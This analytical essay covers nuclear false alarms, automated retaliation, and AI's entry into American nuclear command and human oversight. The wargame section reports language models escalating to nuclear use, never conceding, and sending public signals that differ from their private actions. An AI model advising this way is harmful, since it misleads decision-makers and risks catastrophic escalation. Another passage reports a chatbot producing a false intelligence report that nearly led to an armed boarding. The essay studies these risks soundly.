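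On 25 January 1995, a Norwegian-American team launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia, but the message apparently did not reach the radar crews. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects the conflicting accounts. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and that the alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, though reportedly not the missile crews. Officers followed the rocket's path, saw it was heading towards Spitsbergen and stood down within minutes.

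Podvig rates the danger that day at three out of ten, though some American writers claim that a global nuclear war almost began. The main evidence for a crisis among Russia's leaders is Yeltsin's statement that he had used the briefcase, and he had a motive to remind the West of Russia's arsenal while the war in Chechnya was making his army look weak. Podvig thinks it quite plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later.

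### Would an automatic rule have fired?

The likelihood of a mistaken launch depends on what the system is programmed to count as an attack. The table applies three simple rules to the four alarms.

| Alarm | Launch on any warning of attack | Launch only if satellites and radar agree | Launch on nuclear explosions and lost links |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Fires | Does not fire, if it reads the sensors directly | Does not fire |
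| June 1980 | Fires | Does not fire, if it reads the sensors directly | Does not fire |
| September 1983 | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| January 1995 | Fires, if one missile is enough | Probably does not fire | Does not fire |

Strategic Air Command followed something like the first rule in 1980, though a person carried it out. The duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of missile attack, and he did so on 3 June. Three days later, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and the bombers went on alert again. The Air Force then told the duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds under most conditions. Neither mistake did much harm, because bomber crews can shut down their engines.

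Much of the officers' work in 1979 and 1980 was comparing data feeds, which software can do faster than people. Petrov, in 1983, was reasoning about how an enemy would start a war. A programmer could have turned that into a rule too, for instance by requiring at least ten missiles. Such a rule would have stopped the 1983 alarm but not those of 1979 and 1980, when the displays showed hundreds of missiles or more. It would also have screened out a decapitation strike with a handful of warheads, which is the kind of attack that automated retaliation is supposed to answer.

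People can also depart from a rule that does not fit the situation. In October 1979 a radar on the American west coast reported, with high confidence, that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. Odom noted in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the duty officer should technically have started an emergency call to Brzezinski, Brown and the country's top general. Those on duty considered the call but did not start it at once. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Such unexpected cases are the main weakness of any fixed program, and GAO, the congressional audit office, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that no system could cover every exception.

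Officers can also follow a checklist too rigidly. Podvig found no good reason why the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference at 2:49 on 3 June, ten minutes after the first one, when everybody already believed the data were wrong. As a result of that decision, an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. In Podvig's view, having a human in the loop does not guarantee safety if the procedures assume that the enemy may attack at any minute.

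### How often is an alarm real?

Even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are very rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and that a serious false alarm comes once a year. In 1,000 years the system would report about 1,001 attacks, and one of them would be real. If r is the yearly rate of real attacks and f is the yearly rate of false alarms that pass the system's checks, then the chance that an alarm is real is

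r / (r + f).

Adding a second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Suppose the second sensor always detects a real attack and wrongly agrees with the first in one of every 100 false alarms. Then f falls from 1 to 0.01. But if half of the false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors, those alarms pass every time and f falls only to about 0.5.

| Illustrative case | False alarms that pass the checks | Chance that an alarm is real |
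|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 a year | About 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors | 1 in 100 years | About 9% |
| Two sensors, half of false alarms with a shared cause | About 1 in 2 years | About 0.2% |

Even rare shared causes matter. If only 1 per cent of false alarms affected both sensors, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 9 to about 5 per cent. A third independent sensor of the same quality would raise the chance from 9 to 91 per cent, but if 1 per cent of false alarms affected all three, it would be only 9 per cent. Designers therefore gain more from making sensors fail for different reasons than from adding sensors.

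Even two fully independent sensors are not good enough for a machine that launches by itself. With these figures, it would have about a 1 per cent chance each year of starting a war by mistake, which would use up the previous section's limit in the first year.

Assuming one serious false alarm a year is reasonable for the Cold War. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven since 1960, or about 0.4 a year. Hart and Goldwater list four conferences at the second-highest level of alarm from the start of 1979 to mid-1980, or nearly three a year. One of the four was about real missiles that Soviet submarines were firing for practice. In the same 18 months, officers held 147 lower-level conferences about detections that might have threatened North America.

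Nobody knows the rate of real attacks, and it is not constant. At one attack a century, the single-sensor alarm would still be real only 1 per cent of the time. But if a severe crisis raised the chance of attack to 5 per cent in a given month, the same alarm would be real about 38 per cent of the time that month. False alarms are so dangerous in a crisis because people then have good reason to believe them.

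Single faults have often affected several parts of real warning systems at once. In 1979 the attack appeared on screens at four separate command posts, which made it look like more than a local fault, but all four were showing the output of one NORAD computer. Fryklund (1962) reported in *4-Minute Nightmare* that an earlier false signal, during the Berlin crisis, sent armed bombers to the runways for four minutes. Strategic Air Command had lost contact with NORAD and with a warning radar in Greenland at the same moment. The lines were supposed to back each other up, but they ran through one relay station, where a motor had overheated.

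Engineers can remove a shared cause once they know about it. According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently began watching the American missile fields from a second, very different angle in the year after Petrov's alarm, so that sunlight could not blind both satellites at once.

### Warning compared with explosions and silence

The fully automated American design would have acted on warning, so it would be exposed to every kind of error above, and it could also miss attacks. Its designers could reduce one problem only by making the other worse. If satellites and radar each detect 90 per cent of real attacks and fail independently, a machine that acts when either detects an attack would miss 1 per cent of attacks, while one that needs both would miss 19 per cent. The Soviet satellites that watched for launches from American missile fields would not necessarily have seen a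 missile rise from the Norwegian Sea. A rule requiring both sensors might have stopped a machine from launching by mistake in 1995, but it might also have stopped it from responding to a real submarine attack from the same place.

Perimeter avoids most of these false alarms by requiring both explosions and lost communication links, because sunlight, test software and research rockets do not shake the ground or raise radiation levels. This protection depends on how the data reach the machine. In June 1980 a faulty chip caused a display to show, falsely, that missiles had already hit the United States. A retaliation system that took its reports of explosions from such a display, instead of from its own sensors, could make the same error as a warning system.

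Lost communication links are much weaker evidence of attack than explosions, but anything that cuts communications could satisfy half of Perimeter's trigger. Blair (1997) reported that thieves digging up communication cables for their copper severely disrupted operations at Russian nuclear weapons centres seven times in the autumn of 1996. He also wrote that critical devices and computers sometimes switched into combat mode for no apparent reason.

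An example with invented figures shows how much the other half helps. Suppose that links to the high command fail for one hour a year, and that a nuclear explosion that is not part of an attack happens on the country's territory once in 100 years. That rate is a pessimistic guess, because no nuclear weapon accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion. If the two events are unrelated, they will coincide about once in a million years. But an explosion in or near the capital, from an accident or a terrorist bomb, could itself destroy the links. If one stray explosion in ten did so, the machine's conditions would be met by mistake once in 1,000 years, as often as a real attack in the earlier example. In practice the risk is lower, because leaders normally leave Perimeter off.

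A launch after a real explosion could also hit the wrong country, since seismic and radiation sensors cannot show who sent the bomb.

The Soviet design could also fail to launch after a real attack. If an enemy killed the leaders with conventional weapons, the sensors would detect no nuclear explosion. If one link to the General Staff survived but nobody with authority was left at the other end, the system would treat the high command as alive and might shut down. An enemy could also destroy the command rockets before they launched. These failures weaken deterrence but do not start a war, so a designer can reasonably accept more of them in return for fewer mistaken launches.

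Odom drew a different lesson from the American alarms. In June 1980 he urged Brzezinski to invest in a command system that could survive a very large attack, so that a president could choose when to respond rather than be limited to "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD" (*Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*).

### Training on attacks that never happened

A machine learning model trained to tell real attacks from false ones could learn what sunlight, test launches and falling debris look like, because the warning systems have recorded plenty of harmless events. American officers held 3,703 routine conferences from the start of 1979 to mid-1980, nearly all about real events that the sensors had detected, and Forden and colleagues write that Russia has built up an enviable database of natural phenomena. But Horowitz pointed out that the model would have only simulations of nuclear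 attacks to learn from.

The false data in the 1979 alarm came from a simulated attack designed to resemble a real one. A model trained on such simulations would probably have classified the attack as real with very high confidence, because the data matched its training examples so well. An engineer could prevent this by feeding the model raw sensor data from a separate channel, and a better model would not remove the need for that channel.

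A second difficulty is that models tend to be least reliable on inputs unlike their training data, and they may still be confident. In 1983 an unusual alignment of sun, cloud and satellite caused a false alarm in a system that had only just entered service. The 1995 rocket was much bigger than the hundreds launched earlier from the same Norwegian site, so the record of harmless launches would not have been a good guide. A real war would be even less familiar, with damaged sensors and perhaps an enemy trying to deceive them.

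Nobody could test an automated launch system long enough to trust it. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in T years of testing, one can be 95 per cent confident that its yearly rate is below 3/T. To show with that confidence that a system would launch by mistake less than once in 1,000 years, its owner would need about 3,000 years of realistic operation without a mistaken launch. Engineers can simulate that many years on a computer, but only with the kinds of failure they have thought of.

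The Soviet computer model VRYAN, named from the Russian initials for "surprise nuclear missile attack", shows a problem with the inputs themselves. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, used it to judge whether the United States was gaining enough of an advantage to strike first. According to an American intelligence review of the 1983 war scare, written in 1990 and declassified in 2015, the model combined about 40,000 weighted indicators into a single figure for Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Analysts regarded 60 percent as safe, and in 1984 the figure was about 45 percent.

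Moscow also ordered its intelligence officers abroad to look for signs of war preparations, such as lights on late at night in government buildings or unusual appeals for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, though they did not believe in them. The reports then seemed to confirm the leaders' fears, and Moscow asked for more. A more powerful algorithm would have worked from the same distorted reports. The fear did have some basis, since the American review concluded that Washington might "have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". VRYAN could not launch anything, and no known evidence connects it to a launch order.

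### Could better AI reduce false alarms?

Better software could probably reduce false alarms by a lot. All four alarms had features that well-designed software might have caught: displays that did not match the sensors, missile counts that changed at random, launches that appeared only when the sun was in line with the satellite, and a rocket heading away from Russia. Some of the repairs needed only ordinary programming. After June 1980, NORAD added software to check that outgoing messages matched the data behind them, and it changed the dummy message so that it no longer looked like an attack. A modern AI system could also monitor every feed at once and look for faults that no one had listed in advance, and fatigue or fear would not affect it.

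Suppose AI cut serious false alarms from one a year to one in ten years. In the illustration above, a single-sensor alarm would then be real about 1 per cent of the time. The chance that an alarm from two independent sensors was real would rise from 9 per cent to about 50 per cent, a large improvement for a president who has to judge the alarm. But if half of the remaining false alarms had a cause that affected both sensors, that chance would be only about 2 per cent. AI could make shared causes rarer by finding them, or more common if the same model interpreted the data from every sensor.

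Software can reduce warning errors without having the power to launch missiles. If a warning system errs, officers can still check the sensors themselves, but if the same system controlled the missiles, its remaining errors would become launches.

Software that became very good at dismissing false alarms might also dismiss a real attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry about human operators. Officers coped well with bad data in June 1980, but the senators doubted whether they could have handled a real attack that followed a stream of stray signals.

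### Estimates of inadvertent war

Published estimates of the risk of accidental nuclear war differ widely because most of their inputs are guesses. One of the most detailed is in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), by Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler. They estimated how often serious false alarms happen, how often the two countries are in a crisis, and how likely a leader is to launch in response to an alarm. If a mistaken launch is possible at any time, they put the annual risk between a few hundredths of 1 per cent and about 7 per cent. The risk is lower if a mistaken launch is possible only in a crisis. They had some data on American false alarms but almost none on how a leader would respond to the most serious kind, since no president is known to have faced one.

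In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the cryptographer Martin Hellman estimated only the risk of full-scale war arising from crises like the one over Cuba in 1962. He put the chance of such a crisis at about 2 per cent a year, the chance that it would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 per cent, and the chance that this would escalate to full-scale war at 10 to 50 per cent. Multiplied together, these give 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year. His figure includes deliberate escalation and leaves out false alarms in calm times, so it is not directly comparable with Barrett and colleagues' estimate.

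The historical record cannot narrow these ranges much. No accidental nuclear war has happened in the roughly 66 years since long-range missiles and warning radars came into service. By the rule of thumb above, a constant risk of more than about 4.5 per cent a year is therefore unlikely, but the record is compatible with any lower risk.

None of these estimates describes automated launch. Barrett and colleagues include the chance that a leader faced with a false alarm decides not to launch. A machine that acted on warning would remove that chance, so it would launch by mistake whenever a false alarm met its conditions. In the illustration, that happened once a century with independent sensors and once every two years when the sensors' errors had shared causes.

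## Where is AI entering nuclear command, and does the human still decide?

In the United States, AI is entering nuclear command mainly through tasks that precede any launch decision, such as sorting warning data, analysing intelligence and defending networks. No public evidence shows an American AI system recommending or ordering a nuclear strike. A human still makes the final choice, but how well that works as a safeguard depends on whether the people deciding can check the software's output, and they may have only minutes to do so.

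### From sensor to order

Computers have done much of the detection work for decades. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), American early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. Machine learning could help distinguish missiles from other objects more precisely. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the U.S. Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators have fewer false tracks to rule out. In November 2026 Agahi still described the software's success as uncertain, so it is safer to treat it as a project than as a working part of the warning system.

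In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, announced a broader plan for software to combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence, and to point out connections that human analysts might miss. This would move AI from the first rung of the ladder of automation to the second, because choosing which connections matter is part of assessing a threat. It would also mean that one model's errors could affect the data from every source.

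| Step | What machines do now | AI under development or proposed | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Detect and track launches, partly automatically | Discard false tracks, recognise faulty sensors | Operators |
| Assessment | Process and display sensor data | Combine sensor data with intelligence and suggest connections | Officers at the warning and command centres |
| Decision | Connect the president with advisers | Present information and options more clearly | The president |
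| Order | Transmit an encrypted message | Carry orders faster and more securely | Command-centre staff and launch crews |

American officials rule out automating the decision itself. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a defence intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI would improve the command's decisions but that the military must never let AI make them. He also asked for research into how AI might enter nuclear decisions indirectly. That research has become more relevant because the Pentagon has since spread AI through most of the work around nuclear command.

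Scharre and Depp found that nuclear operations were a lower priority for the Pentagon's use of AI than areas such as military operations and office work. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to speed up military AI. Under the memo announcing it, three million civilian and military personnel would get direct access to leading models "at all classification levels", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools, under different orders and safety standards.

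Suppliers cannot be relied on to set the limits either. Desmarais (2026) writes in *AI on the battlefield* that when the AI company Anthropic refused to remove guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon cancelled the company's contract and turned to OpenAI.

Much less is public about Russia and China. Khalin says Perimeter can work automatically, but fixed rules would be enough for that, without AI. More relevantly, Podvig says computers already do much of the work of assessing Russian warning data, though he does not specify what kind of software they run. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, finds that Chinese strategists, like American ones, see AI as a way to make better and faster decisions in a future war. This is good evidence that they are interested in AI, but very weak evidence of what Chinese warning centres have installed. Outsiders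 cannot tell whether either country is ahead of or behind the United States in this field.

### The case for AI support

The most obvious benefit of AI is better warning. Agahi suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and look for sensor readings that indicate broken equipment. Satellites and radars also now collect more data than analysts may be able to process in a crisis, which is another reason to use AI.

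AI could also give the president more time. Suppose officers need six minutes to assess an alarm, which leaves the president eight minutes to decide. If software cut the assessment to three minutes, the president would have eleven. If a missile from a nearby submarine left the president only two minutes, the same saving would raise that to five. The president could use the extra time to call Moscow or wait for data from another sensor.

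Software cannot shorten the wait for radar confirmation, which is the most important check when the satellites are wrong. If faster assessment only led officials to expect a faster decision, AI would make it less likely that radar confirmation arrives before they decide.

Agahi also separates detecting a launch from judging whether it is a threat. Judging the threat depends on the political and military context, which an AI system may lack. In 1995 Russian radar correctly detected a large rocket rising from Norway, but the officers did not know what it was for.

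In a 2024 article, Scharre and Depp argued that bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks. One advantage of the slow pace they described two years later is that the Pentagon can learn how these tools fail in conventional operations before it depends on them for nuclear warning, and it has already had some lessons.

### How a decision becomes a formality

If software one day filters the warning data, writes the summary and ranks the strike options, the president will still read out the code, so a human will be in the loop by any formal definition. But the president will have seen only what the software passed on. The option at the top of the list will be more likely to be chosen because of its position, and "wait" may not be on the list. With six minutes left, nobody is likely to ask for the data that the software discarded. If the advisers on the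 line have all read the same summary, their agreement will add almost no new evidence.

A human check works much like the second sensor in the previous section, and its value depends mostly on how often officers really check the software's output. If the software gives one serious false alarm a year and officers catch 99 out of 100, one gets through about once a century. If they accept the output without checking half the time, one gets through about every two years, however careful they are the other half.

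Experiments suggest that people check a computer's work less than they think they do. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students with no aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, roughly two-thirds of responses followed it, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students knew the gauges were reliable.

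These were students in a laboratory, and a missile-warning officer has far more training, but training helps only if it covers the machine's failures. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft and could reconsider their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, participants' confidence and how the researchers described the AI also affected the results.

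The participants were ordinary members of the public with nothing at stake, so the study cannot show how officers in a command centre would behave. It suggests that a short introductory course could be worse than none, because it may take an officer from mild distrust to overconfidence. A plan to give AI tools to three million people will produce many users with that level of knowledge. Distrust can also be dangerous, since an officer who ignores software because it is unfamiliar may ignore a correct warning.

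Bad design can also cause trained crews to make mistakes. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. In a review, the Navy admitted that designers tend to add automation without thinking about its effect on operators who learned on older equipment.

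Targeting in recent wars shows how the demand for speed can weaken human review. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Checking each name properly would have sacrificed much of the speed that made the system attractive.

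The American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is a more disputed example. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Agahi presents it as a case of relying on AI-assisted intelligence without enough checking, and Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in a targeting system. But former officials and people familiar with the campaign blame humans, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). These accounts can be reconciled. Humans are responsible for keeping a target list up to date, but American forces struck 1,000 targets on that first day, or about one every 90 seconds. Even with many teams working in parallel, that pace leaves little time to notice an old entry.

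### The false report about a Chinese ship

The most relevant warning for nuclear command came from an incident that involved no nuclear weapons. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the U.S. military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

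The military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board it and military aircraft were already in the air, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, which an analyst at a special operations command had compiled, and found that the analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. The analyst had been using it to combine public information with secret signals intelligence, according to Greenbaum's *How An AI Chatbot Seemingly 'Almost Started A War'* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for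 comment.

One of the sources said that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The claim about war is one person's opinion. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but a state can be embarrassed in this way without going to war. American officials made a similar mistake without a chatbot in 1993, when they wrongly insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port with China's consent and found none, and no war followed. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, though how much more is guesswork.

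Humans did stop the operation, which is a point in favour of human control, but they stopped it very late. By then, people had circulated the report, planned the interception and sent the aircraft, apparently without any of them checking where the claim came from. In the Jerusalem Post's retelling, the analyst discovered the error, but in CNN's text the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the mistake. The difference matters because, in CNN's account, the useful check came from people other than the report's author.

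Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources. Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. He may be right, but he also points out that nobody outside knows exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. The analyst may have trusted it too much, or checked it against material that was also misleading.

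The people who acted on the claim clearly received it as an intelligence report rather than a chatbot's answer, so even an officer who was properly sceptical of AI would have had no reason to apply that scepticism. A rule requiring a human in the loop does nothing to prevent this, since there were humans at every step.

AI could influence a nuclear decision indirectly, as Cotton feared, even if the sensors worked as designed and no AI touched the nuclear system. Officers interpret an alarm in the light of what they already believe about the enemy. By the previous section's arithmetic, a chatbot's false report that an enemy was preparing to strike could make officials treat an alarm as 38 per cent likely to be real when the right figure was 1 per cent. A chatbot could not have put a false missile on a radar screen, and the nuclear warning system has better safeguards than an analyst's desk.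 But the officials who caught the error about the ship had at least enough time to reread a document, which they might not have after a missile warning.

### Language models in simulated crises

An analyst or adviser may also ask a language model what to do next, or what an enemy will do. To study how such models reason about nuclear crises, researchers have had them play national leaders. An influential early study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, including Schneider (2024), used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat. Some of the fictional crises resembled Russia's invasion of Ukraine or China's threat to Taiwan, according to Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025). The models tended to escalate, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. All five models are now obsolete, and the study is mainly of historical interest.

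In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three later models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The players led two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move, and simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

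Each model took 14 of the 42 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself. Payne reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Highest level reached, out of 14 sides | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes or above | 9 | 4 | 5 |
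| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

These numbers are very high compared with real history, in which no nuclear power has used the weapons in a crisis since 1945. But the second row may overstate actual use. It counts every action that scored 450 or more, and a threat of strategic strikes scored 850, so a player that threatened such strikes without having fired anything would apparently count as having used tactical weapons.

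The last row is also less alarming than it looks. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war; it chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and a simulated accident raised each choice to all-out war. Payne writes in a footnote that the model chose all-out war while calling it "limited", but the main text makes clear that the model was describing the smaller campaign. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, which it did once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about the fear of a first strike.

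GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games it reached the tactical level on one of the six sides it played, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline it reached that level on all eight sides and won six. The median of its highest score per game rose from 175, roughly the level of nuclear posturing, to 900. Someone who tested the model only without a deadline would have thought it restrained, even passive. This is the most important result for decision support, because a nuclear alarm always comes with a deadline. However, the deadlines were part of scenarios that also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. Payne acknowledges this, but thinks the deadlines are the most likely explanation because the models behaved consistently across scenarios.

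The models never chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 available actions. The most accommodating action they did choose, returning to the starting position, made up about 7 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have led the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possibility is that they were trying to win a game. Every game had a winner, most ended in a knockout, and giving up ground moved a side towards defeat.

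The prompts may also have encouraged escalation. The briefing gave one of the two leaders a reputation for unpredictability, which the models then described as a strategic asset. In one scenario, Claude noted that, according to its instructions, the opportunity might not come again. A model playing a risk-tolerant leader whose opportunity may soon pass is partly following its instructions when it escalates. The simulated accidents could only raise the level of an action, and the opponent never learned that they were accidents. They occurred in 86 per cent of games, so in most games at least one side reacted to unintended aggression.

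Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that did. It used a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to the wording of the scenario. That study used earlier models, but it makes it harder to attribute the aggression in Payne's game to the game's design alone. Because of the sensitivity to wording, an official who describes a crisis to a chatbot in alarming terms may get alarming advice back and mistake it for an independent opinion.

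The models also made mistakes in prediction, a job that somebody might really give them. They were often accurate in open-ended games, but deadlines led them into errors. Before one defeat, Gemini wrote that its opponent's record of empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, then predicted that no strike would come. Claude, far ahead with one turn left after its current move, interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness and lost to a sudden escalation. An adviser that extrapolates from past behaviour will be least useful when an enemy changes course, as in a surprise attack.

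Payne wants to use simulations for strategic analysis, provided researchers first calibrate them against human reasoning. He does not propose putting language models in command. His results do not predict what a newer model would advise in a real command centre, with different instructions and no score to win. But they are a good reason for any government that uses a model for advice to test it under time pressure, with several wordings of the same crisis, and with waiting or compromise as an acceptable result.

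### What a real decision needs

A president or officer can reject a machine's assessment only if there is something to compare it with. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command could ask NORAD what the sensors were detecting. If an AI system combined all the data into one assessment, the raw readings would still need to go separately to people who know how to interpret them. That would be hard to maintain, because skills fade when software does the work every day and a budget office may see the separate channel as duplication.

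Checks inside the software are useful but do not replace that channel. After the Minab strike, Palantir changed Maven, the targeting system it builds for the Pentagon, to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This second review may well catch outdated entries, but it will not catch an error that the system repeats.

The false report about the ship calls for a different remedy. An intelligence report should state which of its claims came from an AI tool and what evidence supports them, and anyone who copies such a claim into another document must copy that label too. Training should include exercises in which the software gives wrong answers with high stated confidence, so that officers see its failures before they depend on it. A tool that ranks possible responses should always include waiting as an option and show what the president would lose by waiting.

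All of this takes time, which the software was supposed to save. Three minutes saved in assessment shrink the human role if they are used to launch sooner, but expand it if they are used to call the radar site. A president who trusts the submarines and their communications can more easily take the time for that call.

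## What did the United States and China agree in 2024, and has it held?

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that either country has since let a machine make that decision. But by the American account neither was about to do so in 2024, so this is weak evidence that the statement restrains them. Its wording rules out little beyond a computer ordering a launch by itself. President Trump and Xi discussed AI in 2026 and, according to the American side, agreed that a human should be involved in any major military operation. The AI commitments they announced that September and November do not mention nuclear weapons.

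### What the Lima sentence covers

The two presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary of their meeting. The sentence appears in a paragraph about AI, after a statement on the need to address the risks of AI systems and make them safer, and before one stressing that military AI should be developed "in a prudent and responsible manner". But the sentence does not mention AI, so taken literally it applies to any machine, including one that follows fixed rules, as Perimeter does.

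The leaders affirmed the need to "maintain" human control, but they made no promise to act, signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. The word "maintain" implies that humans already have control, so neither government had to change anything to comply.

The agreement's wording does not specify which human must have "human control", or how much that person must know. An officer with pre-delegated authority to launch would satisfy it, as would the duty officers in Perimeter's bunker. So would a president who has six minutes left to decide and picks the first option on a list ranked by software.

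The phrase that most limits the Lima sentence is "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence does not cover software that dismisses a warning as false, judges an attack to be real, ranks the options or chooses the targets, because such software does not itself decide to use a weapon. It may still leave the human little to decide. The sentence also does not cover the machines that then carry the order to the missiles.

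Orders given in advance are the hardest case. An administration that built the fully automated version of Lowther and McGiffin's system could argue that the president had made the decision by approving the list of responses beforehand. That argument is not absurd, since few people would say that a British prime minister's sealed letter takes the decision away from humans, even though the prime minister may be dead when the captain opens it. But the captain is a person who must conclude that Britain has been destroyed, and in the American design nobody would check the machine's conclusion. Controlling a decision normally includes being able to hold back if the facts turn out to be different, which a president who is asleep or dead when the machine acts cannot do.

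The sentence is therefore better read as excluding fully automated launch, the highest of the four levels of automation, and allowing the three below it. The leaders could have removed the doubt by adding that a human must act after the alarm.

### A broader text that China had declined

The United States, Britain and France had already promised more than this in a working paper submitted to the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

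In the 2022 promise, "informing" covers the warning and advice that come before the decision, and "executing" covers the launch order that follows it. Software can still take part, since people only have to stay involved and in control, and governments could argue for a long time about which actions are "critical". But letting software alone judge whether a missile warning was real would be hard to reconcile with the 2022 promise, though it would be consistent with the Lima sentence.

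In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. That September, governments at a summit on military AI in Seoul produced a non-binding document whose nuclear clause closely followed the 2022 wording, but China did not endorse the document.

After the Lima meeting, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese, according to the White House transcript. He said only that the two countries did not have this agreement when Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, a year earlier, and that they had it now.

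Beijing may not have changed its position much. The Seoul document's nuclear clause covered the steps that inform a launch decision as well as the decision, and most of the document was about military AI in general, although the reporter described it as a ban on using AI in nuclear launches. In Lima, China could accept human control of the launch decision without limiting its use of AI in warning and planning. China may also have cared more about the setting than the wording. In Lima it was one of two equal parties, whereas in Seoul it would have been one of dozens of countries endorsing a text that the United States favoured. The public evidence does not show which mattered more.

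The United States gave up nothing by accepting the narrower version, because its 2022 promise still stood. But the only standard it now shared with China was weaker than that promise.

### Sullivan's case for starting small

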